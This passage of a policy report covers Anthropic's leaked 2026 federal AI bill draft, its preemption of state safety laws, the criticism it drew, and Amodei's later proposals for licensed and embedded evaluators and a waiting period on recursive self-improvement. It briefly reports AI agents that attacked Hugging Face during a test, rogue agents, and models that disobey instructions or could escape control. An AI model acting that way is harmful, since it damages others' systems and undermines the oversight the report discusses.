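None of the three state laws specifically lets officials suspend a model, so the bar would mainly have affected later laws and lawsuits. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, for example, California's legislature could not have let the attorney general ask a judge to take the responsible model offline until its developer fixed it. The bar would also have limited the common law that the draft otherwise preserved. A court can usually order a defendant to pay for harm or to stop causing it. Under the draft, someone injured by a model could still have sued for damages, but a state judge could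 not have shut the model down to prevent a catastrophe.

States could apparently still have suspended a model for other reasons, such as harm to children. Nuclear law similarly makes a state's power depend on its reason for acting, which has led to disputes about what that reason really is. In 1976, California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law prevented the state from regulating nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because it accepted that California was worried about the cost. A state that wanted to suspend a frontier model would have had a similar incentive to cite a reason other than catastrophic risk.

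The FRONTIER Act restricts only federal officials from using other ways to limit a model. It would prevent states from requiring developers to get a safety certificate before releasing a model, because its clause on outside verification covers that requirement. But it preserves generally applicable state laws, so a state court could probably still stop a dangerous model as a public nuisance.

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's stricter rule is that developers usually offer the same model across the country, so a judge in one state could disrupt its use in the other 49. The Fable 5 order had already shown that a restriction on some users can take a model away from everyone. Sending all such cases to one federal court would avoid conflicting orders.

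However, the draft let only Commerce bring a case to that court, so if the Secretary of Commerce decided not to act, no state could have asked a judge to act instead. The Secretary would also control the emergency power under the FRONTIER Act, but state courts would remain a possible fallback.

The Act would also let states help enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general who opt in would receive evaluators' reports and could sue developers for fines and for orders to comply. Hashim and Stanciuc did not describe a similar role for attorneys general in Anthropic's draft.

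The FRONTIER Act would override more state law on lawsuits against evaluators than Anthropic's draft reportedly did. It would make a licensed evaluator immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from willful misconduct. Even then, plaintiffs would have to use a special federal claim. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft kept common-law liability. That liability would have mattered more under a system without licenses, since Bullock argued that in Illinois the uncertain threat of a lawsuit was the only thing discouraging companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors.

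### How long preemption would last

The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have limited preemption to three years, but the FRONTIER Act has no such limit. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no expiry date either. Hashim wrote that with the state laws gone, only Congress could have made the rules stricter, which suggests that preemption would have been permanent.

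An expiry date matters less if an agency can update the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act dropped the time limit but would let an agency tighten the requirements. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no such power, so if the draft's rules had proved too weak, states would have had to wait for Congress to strengthen them.

Congress can take a long time to restore state powers. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted them from many state lending laws, including laws against predatory loans. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the mortgage crisis.

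### What the states would have given up

The main objection to the clause was that it would replace state rules with weaker federal ones that states could not improve. In the roughly nine months between California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, the strictest state standard had gone from requiring companies to publish a safety framework to requiring them to pay an outsider to check that they followed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* listed two further bills with the same core priorities, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. Under the draft, neither state could have added to the federal rules on the three preempted subjects.

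Commenting on the June discussion draft, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," Roll Call reported. Anthropic's draft would have met that test on some points. It included a procedure for blocking a model, which no state law has, and its evaluators would have looked for dangers in the models themselves, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its framework. But Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, so the broader evaluations that replaced the Illinois audits might have been done by unqualified people.

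The draft could also have overridden state laws long before their replacements worked, a risk the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned about in June when discussing another federal proposal. Preemption can take effect immediately, but developing evaluation methods and finding enough qualified assessors would take years. Anthropic's draft would have shortened the wait for evaluators by letting them register without a license, but it could not have sped up the development of reliable tests. Incident reporting could also have suffered during the change, because California already had an office receiving reports and Commerce would have had to set one up.

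### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Jay Obernolte's office. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic lead sponsor, said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

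In the autumn of 2026, the patchwork of state laws on frontier safety was still small. The three laws shared most of their definitions, and a company could largely satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline for each kind of incident (24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, otherwise 72) and hiring an auditor who met the Illinois standard. Compliance could become harder as more states passed laws or their agencies interpreted similar words differently. If one state required a test that another state's security rules prohibited, a company could not comply with both by following the stricter rule. None of the three laws created such a conflict, so the argument against a patchwork was mainly about future problems.

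Bullock made a stronger argument for federal rules by pointing to the limits of what state governments can do. He thought Illinois had written its audit requirement well but could not run a complicated technical program for companies based in other states. New York's financial regulator might face constitutional limits if it tried to closely regulate California software companies. The Commerce Department has more staff and decades of experience writing detailed rules.

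This supports federal regulation, but it is only weak support for Anthropic's draft. Much of the advantage Bullock described comes from letting a federal agency write rules for evaluators and revise them as it learns. The draft would have moved responsibility to the Commerce Department without giving it the power to write those rules.

Supporters of preemption also argued that it would help a bill pass Congress. Cimino said some members had "deep reservations" about passing an AI law that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. Obernolte had supported the 2025 freeze on state AI laws and would have been a difficult partner on a bill that let every state go further. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that President Trump was also urging Congress to override state AI rules. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER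 Act's Democratic sponsors, defended the compromise by saying the country needed a bill that could "actually pass this Congress".

But preemption could also lose a bill votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so an AI bill would have needed some Democratic votes even if every Republican supported it. Many Democrats objected to preemption, and the Senate had rejected the 2025 freeze almost unanimously. Trahan later dropped preemption of stronger state laws from her own revised bill.

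Cimino was therefore probably right that some lawmakers would insist on preemption, but that leaves open how much to offer them. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's text could serve as a template or anchor for negotiations. A lawmaker who wanted weaker rules could point out that even the company best known for supporting regulation had accepted preemption in return for unlicensed evaluators and a court procedure that Commerce would find hard to use. Supporters of stricter rules would then have to bargain up from that position.

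### Nuclear plants, medical devices and Anthropic's condition

Cimino also defended preemption on its merits. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". He said preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and national policy should generally be stronger and broader than what individual states could enact. He cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as precedents.

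In both cases, federal oversight is much stricter than it would have been under the draft. A company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the company to shut it down. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve most high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. Anthropic's draft required no federal approval before a developer released a model, and Commerce would have had to persuade a judge before stopping one.

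Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show how the strength of federal review can affect preemption. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a faulty pacemaker that the FDA had allowed onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to earlier devices. The Court let her state-law claims proceed and noted that a review for equivalence took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the device had gone through the full approval process, and the Court held that federal law preempted the patient's claims over its safety. The draft would have overridden state AI safety rules without anything comparable to the FDA's full review.

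The comparison favors Anthropic in one respect, because the draft preserved common-law liability, while federal device law can prevent injured patients from suing under state law, as it did in *Riegel*. Cimino could also fairly call much of the clause narrow, because it covered a limited set of subjects, kept several kinds of state law and resolved doubts in the states' favor. The bar on state suspensions is harder to defend as narrow, although it matched a function the draft gave to Commerce.

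The draft did not meet the condition that the federal standard be very strong. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, and Anthropic's own June proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, supports it. The framework made preemption conditional on a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. It also clearly recommended that the government develop standards for evaluators, but the draft prohibited the Commerce Department from setting any. The draft therefore offered preemption in return for weaker federal requirements than Anthropic had publicly asked for four months earlier.

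Poor supervision may explain some of the mismatch. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

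## The leak, the criticism and the promise to rewrite, October 2026

Anthropic defended its draft without reservation on 16 October 2026. Two days later, its head of federal affairs said that the company would rewrite the preemption clause and that other parts of the draft could be improved.

### From publication to retreat

Politico obtained the confidential text and learned of the lobbying from three people who spoke anonymously, according to Bot Mutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft without qualification in a statement to Politico, presenting it as the Advanced AI Framework in legislative form and calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The draft was, however, weaker than the framework on evaluators and preemption.

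Criticism began within hours. CNA in Singapore had published the Reuters story by 6:37 p.m. Washington time. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Charlie Bullock of LawAI posted about the draft on X between about 8:45 and 9:35 that evening, judging by the timestamps in the IDs of the posts that Hashim later linked to. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published his first analysis on Saturday.

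General news coverage focused on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The summary of Bloomberg's story that Deccan Chronicle ran on Sunday was about these figures, and TechSpot put both in its headline. The specialists cared more about procedure. Hashim's article criticizes the unlicensed evaluators, the court procedure, the preemption of state law and the lack of any power to update the rules, but it doesn't object to the thresholds. Anthropic could answer complaints about the numbers by pointing out that California's legislature had chosen them, but this didn't address the specialists' objections.

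Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X at about 5:30 p.m. on Sunday, 18 October. Mowshowitz called Cimino's post "the closest thing to an official response" to the criticism. Cimino described the draft more modestly than the spokesperson had, as language the company had "suggested for discussion". He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted and agreed that it could be better in places. He also addressed four lines of criticism and said that Anthropic planned to update the preemption wording.

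The promise to rewrite therefore dates from 18 October. Hashim reported it on Monday, quoting Cimino's admission that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc reported on Tuesday that Anthropic had told lawmakers the same. Also on Tuesday, Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the frontier lab that promoted safety, was "on the defensive". But the first version of the story was still spreading. TechCrunch published an article that day in which a spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine, and on Wednesday Bot Mutiny repeated the "sensible policies" defense without mentioning the promised rewrite in its opening summary.

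### Safety advocates

Most of the named critics worked on AI safety policy and had wanted Anthropic to succeed in Washington. Hashim explained that they took the draft so badly because Anthropic had for years justified building frontier models partly by arguing that a leading developer has influence in Washington and can push for rules strong enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The draft showed how the company had used that influence. If it asked for less than what two members of Congress had already proposed, the argument for building the models was weaker.

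The advocates agreed that the draft was too weak, but they wanted different things.

Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode had co-sponsored California's SB 53, one of the laws the draft would have overridden. He wanted courts to consider the danger of leaving a model in use when deciding whether to block it, and he didn't want a new federal law to make blocking orders harder to get.

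Bullock was the critic most sympathetic to a federal law. In July he had urged Congress to fix the Great American AI Act instead of abandoning it, and he objected to the quality of the audits that Anthropic's draft would produce. A licensing rule and a narrower preemption clause would have addressed much of his criticism.

Nat Purser of AVERI also objected conditionally. She could accept the loss of many state safety laws if Congress created a federal system that could adapt as AI changed. Giving the Commerce Department rulemaking power would have met much of her objection.

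Hashim wanted more than a repaired draft. He argued that the FRONTIER Act dated from June and July, when AI safety mattered much less in politics. Since then the public had learned of a series of incidents involving rogue AI agents, employees of AI companies had warned of disaster, and stronger state laws were on the way. He thought a federal bill written in the autumn should have been stronger than the July one. A weak law passed then could also do lasting damage, because Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it has just dealt with.

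Mowshowitz disagreed most deeply with the company. He accepted that an organization circulating a bill asks for what it thinks it can get, but he objected that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would now reject even on good terms, and he thought these terms were bad. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. Cimino's reply did not reassure him, because it offered minor changes without acknowledging what he saw as the central mistake of circulating such a bill at all.

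A rewrite could address Bullock and Purser's objections, which were to particular provisions. Hashim and Mowshowitz had also lost some trust in Anthropic, which new wording could not easily restore. Trust in the frontier developers was already low among some safety researchers. On 8 October, Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, had run an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio under a headline urging people who prioritize safety to leave those companies.

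### Lawmakers

Bores had a stake in the argument because he sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and the draft would have ended most of the duties the act imposes. Hashim cited Bores's post as an example of the wide criticism. Until then, Bores and Anthropic had shared an opponent, the political committee Leading the Future, which had made Bores its first target. Anthropic's draft therefore reduced its support among politicians who had been on its side.

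Critics kept judging Anthropic's draft against the FRONTIER Act, which drew that bill's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, into the dispute. The comparison was awkward for Anthropic because three House Republicans and three Democrats had already backed licensed evaluators and emergency orders, so the company could not easily argue that no Republican would accept them. But the FRONTIER Act was itself a compromise, in which Trahan had accepted preemption in exchange for more oversight.

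Other Democrats were less willing to accept preemption. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, a short item in a cybersecurity newsletter, said preemption was already dividing Democrats on Capitol Hill. A week before the leak, Hashim and his colleague Veronica Irwin had published an article headed "Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation". Democrats opposed to preemption could use the draft as evidence that a bill written by industry would take away state powers and give little back. The draft made things harder for Democrats who wanted a deal, because a clause much like the one they had accepted in July was now in a bill that safety advocates were attacking.

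### Who should write the rules

A second group of critics objected more to who wrote the draft than to what it said. The technology journalist Brian Merchant made this case on 25 October in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). He rejected the generous reading that Anthropic's leaders genuinely feared their own technology and wanted to let the government step in, and he called the bill "a bad joke". In his view, the company was trying to calm public fears that its own executives and staff had stirred up, and the public should refuse every AI firm's plan for governing AI.

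Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported a cruder version of the same objection from unnamed critics, who called the draft "autocratic" and said it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. That was unfair to Anthropic, since elected legislators in three states had adopted the same figures. The article also raised the more serious question of how much influence developers should have over their own oversight, given that they would pay the evaluators.

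Safety advocates such as Calvin or Bullock could have supported a stronger bill from Anthropic, with licensed evaluators and a workable emergency power, but Merchant would have opposed it because the company would still have been choosing the rules.

He has good grounds for suspicion. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on derivatives, the complex financial contracts that had worsened the 2008 crisis. The bill loosened a restriction on banks that dealt in them, and Congress passed a version of it the next year as part of a large spending law. The bank understood derivatives better than most members of Congress did, and used that knowledge to write a rule in its own favor.

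Short-staffed congressional offices would struggle to do without text from companies, so a more modest remedy is to make such drafts public from the start. Nobody outside a few offices could point out the missing standards in Anthropic's text while it was confidential, but once it was public, several lawyers found the main weaknesses in an evening.

Technology investors and executives were much less prominent among the named critics than lawyers and policy analysts. Silicon Valley's best-known attack on Anthropic's policies that year came before the leak and made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wanted too much regulation. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied in August that plenty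 of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks's criticism fits the FRONTIER Act better than Anthropic's draft, which required no licenses.

### Business, fear or bargaining

Critics and defenders gave three explanations for why a company known for supporting regulation had written a weak bill: its business interests, its fear of the Trump administration, and its judgment of what Congress would pass. Each explains some provisions better than others.

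#### A company about to sell shares

Hashim wrote that the bill read like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns, and Mowshowitz suspected the same of the court procedure. The company had a lot to lose. It had filed confidentially to go public by early June, when it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By October its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to a Tech Times UK headline. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks to its business, such as an official who can take its best model offline without a hearing. Several provisions would have reduced that risk or the cost of compliance. The company could choose its own evaluator, the judge had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, and Commerce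 could never tighten the standards.

The share sale alone does not explain why the autumn text was weaker, because Anthropic was already preparing to go public when it published the stronger Framework in June. Commercial interest also makes the company's behavior in the states hard to explain. In September it split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, compared with every six months under the FRONTIER Act. Amodei later counted Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic had promoted stronger bills.

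Anthropic's federal draft would have canceled a Massachusetts evaluation requirement, but the company could not count on Congress passing anything, and a Massachusetts law would have bound it in the meantime. This weakens the cynical view that supporting the state bill carried little risk for a company also asking Congress to override it. Supporting both texts makes more sense if Anthropic wanted evaluations under a single federal rule, or if its state and federal teams were not coordinating closely.

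#### A company the government had punished

Hashim also saw the draft as a reaction to "a capricious executive branch". He quoted Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

The quarrel began well before the Fable 5 order. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic's lobbying against the proposed freeze on state AI laws was already irritating White House officials in May 2025. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the company sued, alleging that the government had violated its constitutional rights, according to AInauten's *Senate Democrats are trying to codify Anthropic’s red lines on autonomous weapons*.

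The best support for this explanation is the order of events in June. Anthropic released the Framework on Wednesday, 10 June, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 arrived that Friday. A week into the shutdown, the newsletter *AI #173* put the chance of its ending by 1 July at slightly below 50% and said the previous week's policy proposals already seemed quaint. The Framework had left open whether an agency could halt a model on its own authority. The later draft required a judge's order and did not allow the judge to defer to Commerce. Anthropic had an obvious reason to make that choice, because it had just lost its main new product to an unexplained letter.

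Fear of officials could also explain the missing licenses and standards, since a hostile department could license only the evaluators it liked or write a rule aimed at one company. Even some of Anthropic's critics accepted that the government had behaved badly. Hashim, for example, had complained about improvised decisions over who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, and wrote in *Government control of AI has begun* that the government "can't keep making it up as it goes along".

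But fear of the Trump administration does not explain why the draft restricted the states. California, New York and Illinois had taken no comparable action against Anthropic, and it had supported their laws. The company also said that the draft did not replace export controls, the power that Commerce had used against Fable 5, which was a large gap if the draft's main aim was protection from Commerce.

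#### A bill for the Senate

Cimino's explanation was that a text meant to move the discussion forward had to address the concerns of members who insisted on limits to regulation.

Events in the Senate give this some support. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources saw only one AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. It was an unfinished proposal from Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Hashim noted in *Government control of AI has begun* that Cruz was widely seen as the White House's point person on AI legislation. Any bill from this group would have to be acceptable to him, and the White House wanted preemption.

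A supporter of regulation who needs such a senator's vote should propose the strictest bill the senator would prefer to having no law, because a stricter bill that he rejects changes nothing. On this view, the draft's weakness reflects Anthropic's estimate of what the Senate would accept and is little evidence of what the company wanted. However, Cimino did not name the offices that received the text, so it isn't clear that Anthropic wrote it for Cruz and his colleagues.

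Anthropic was important enough to those talks to delay them. In a headline from no later than about 23 October, Newsquawk cited sources of the news outlet Punchbowl as saying that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Newsquawk did not specify the disagreements in the headline. If Anthropic wanted stricter rules than the senators would accept, its draft may have been fairly ambitious by Senate standards. If it wanted looser ones, the commercial explanation becomes more convincing.

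The draft had a serious flaw as a bargaining tactic because it asked for less than Anthropic's own June proposal and less than a bill that already had three Republican sponsors in the House. The other side in a negotiation usually treats the opening request as the maximum. Anthropic could have offered preemption in exchange for licensed evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act did, and dropped the licenses only if Cruz or others insisted.

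The three explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. Fear of the executive branch best explains why the procedure for blocking a model became so much more demanding after June, while bargaining best explains the preemption clause. Commercial interests would have led the company to nearly all the same provisions, so their influence is hard to rule out or prove.

### What Anthropic promised

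Cimino's post sounded conciliatory throughout but contained only one definite commitment, which the table separates from the rest. The table relies on the text of his post as Mowshowitz reproduced it and, for the fourth row, on Hashim's account.

| Subject | What Cimino said | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Anthropic plans to update the wording to match the Framework's intentions and make the states' role clearer | A rewrite, with no date |
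| Thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion | It is "probably time to re-evaluate" them | Willingness to reconsider, with no new figures |
| Blocking a model | The bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power | Further talks |
| Other problems | Future policy proposals would address some of them | Nothing specific |
| Ideas from the pacing essay | Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language | Nothing yet |

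Even the promise on preemption was narrower than it first appeared. Cimino named two areas in which Anthropic wanted to make the states' role clearer: standards for independent evaluators and "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model".

That second phrase could mean that a state may require a developer to be technically able to switch off its own model, as California's SB 1047 would have done in 2024, or that a state may order the developer to switch it off. A rewrite that allowed only the first would have left in place the draft's bar on state suspensions. Cimino's wording fits this narrower meaning better because it refers to the lab's capacity rather than the state's power.

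He also repeated that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting, so the rewritten clause would still have overridden much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic had changed its position only on outside evaluation, the third subject in the original clause.

Matching the Framework's intentions could require much larger changes. To meet its condition for preemption, Anthropic would also have had to strengthen the evaluator and blocking provisions, or drop preemption until Congress passed something stronger. Cimino did not promise to do either. Mowshowitz thought the reply was better than an admission that Anthropic had fully meant the original clause, but still found the position unacceptable.

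Hashim saw some hope that the bill would improve, but objected that it should not have taken public pressure. No revised text had become public by early December 2026. Anthropic had shared the original in confidence, so it could have given a new version to the same offices without outsiders knowing.

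## Amodei's new principles and his account of the draft, November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, about six weeks after the leak, Dario Amodei published principles for federal AI legislation that contradicted the draft on evaluators, state laws and blocking orders. A week later he explained how the draft came about.

### Pressure in November

Anthropic went public on 19 November. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

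The day before, CAIS had led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signers did not name any bill. The leaked draft was the most obvious recent example of such lobbying, but they may not all have had it in mind. One signer is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that another is Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Someone like Soares would find Anthropic's proposals too weak, while an accelerationist would more likely suspect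 the company of using strict rules to burden its competitors. The statement was evidence of wide distrust, but it did not show that the signers agreed about the law.

After the midterm elections, Democrats were set to take control of the House and Senate in January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In October, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino had defended preemption partly as a concession needed to win over members who wanted limits on regulation. Those members would soon have less power, so Anthropic had less to lose politically by giving up a broad preemption clause. President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto a bill.

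### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He based the outline on the view that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

He also defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top. A company that adopts a responsible practice and succeeds commercially puts pressure on its rivals to adopt the practice too. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

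Amodei still rejected a pause. He argued that it was infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the technology would bring great benefits and could be made safe. But he thought companies now had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

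If Amodei is right, a law that forces every US developer to be careful could remove most of the danger, but if Lifland is right, even a perfect version of Amodei's law would provide only some of the time needed. Amodei moved slightly toward Lifland's position in December, when he said that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes.

### The five elements

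Amodei wanted a federal law to include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The table compares these elements, and his positions on blocking models and on state laws, with Hashim and Stanciuc's description of the draft.

| | Anthropic's draft, as reported | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Probably the June Framework's reports, every six months and with major releases | Also whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally |
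| Testing and auditing | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Government agencies, or evaluators they license, test the models |
| Embedded evaluators | Not included | Required at every frontier company |
| Self-improvement | Some provisions on automated research, with no reported speed limit | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pacing | Not included | Capabilities may grow only if safety and security keep up |
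| Blocking a model | A court order against an imminent enumerated risk | An administrative process for any "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| State laws | Overridden on three subjects | States may go further in most areas |

#### Risk assessments

Under the Framework's six-monthly schedule, a company could train a model and use it internally for months before describing its risks in a report. Amodei now wanted an assessment each time training or internal use began. The assessment would have to cover the company's security, its ability to monitor the model, and the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended.

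Internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. A developer can also give an unreleased model access to the company's own code and computers, where it could do the most harm if it were hostile or confused.

An assessment at the start of training is limited because the model doesn't exist yet. The company can examine its own security and extrapolate from earlier models, but it can only forecast the new model's abilities. Someone would also have to decide what happens if a forecast proves wrong halfway through training.

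Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, whereas in June Anthropic had wanted to keep incident reports out of public records.

#### Testing, auditing and the power to block

Licensing was the clearest reversal from the draft. Amodei's second principle would require evaluators to be licensed unless the government did the testing itself. This would address part of Charlie Bullock's objection to unlicensed auditors, but the principle does not specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, so companies might still look for a lenient one.

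Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The decision would follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had made much the same complaint about the Fable 5 order.

In an administrative process, an agency normally makes the first decision under set rules, as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have required Commerce to go to a judge first. Amodei's wording also omits the draft's imminence requirement, list of risks and numerical thresholds, and does not replace them with a measurable test. An official could call a 1 percent chance of disaster unacceptable while the developer called it negligible, so a statute would have to specify whose judgment prevails and when a court could intervene.

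Lifland supported the power but doubted that any procedure could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He still preferred the government's judgment to that of companies weighing the risks of their own products.

#### Embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators have tested models shortly before release, through the kind of interface customers use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, explains what these tests miss. Evaluators might discover that a model sometimes disobeys instructions, but they need access to internal records and staff to find out whether the developer would notice such behavior among thousands of agents working on its own systems.

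GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. They should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They also need to know whom to warn if they find something alarming.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

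That may have been a sensible precaution, but readers had to rely on METR's word. A law could require the company to give the government an unredacted copy, so that an official who could act on the evidence would also see it. The draft had required only periodic evaluations, but by the end of November Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

#### The waiting period

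Companies already use AI to write code, filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently. In the most extreme case, a model could design its successor, which would design the next one, without people understanding or directing the work. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI could not yet do it but might be able to soon, and that any company allowing it would be acting dangerously.

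He proposed a waiting period to keep companies away from that extreme. A developer that had trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. He compared the rule to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

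Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days and immediately uses each one to help develop the next. If it had to wait 60 days before using each model, its researchers would always be working with the previous one. They would still make progress, but with a somewhat weaker assistant, and the lost time would add up over successive generations.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the total effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was limited because the AI model a company already had in use was only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and both delays were much shorter than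 that.

Lifland reached similar figures with his group's model, so the two estimates are not independent. He found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a developer might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

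Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research can apparently start at once, which makes the promise easier to keep but harder to check, because the same agent might fix a security flaw and then speed up a training program. An embedded evaluator with access to the agents' records could check what they worked on.

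The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, described the gap between 14 days and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals that don't, and a law would remove this problem by making all of them wait. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own period over time.

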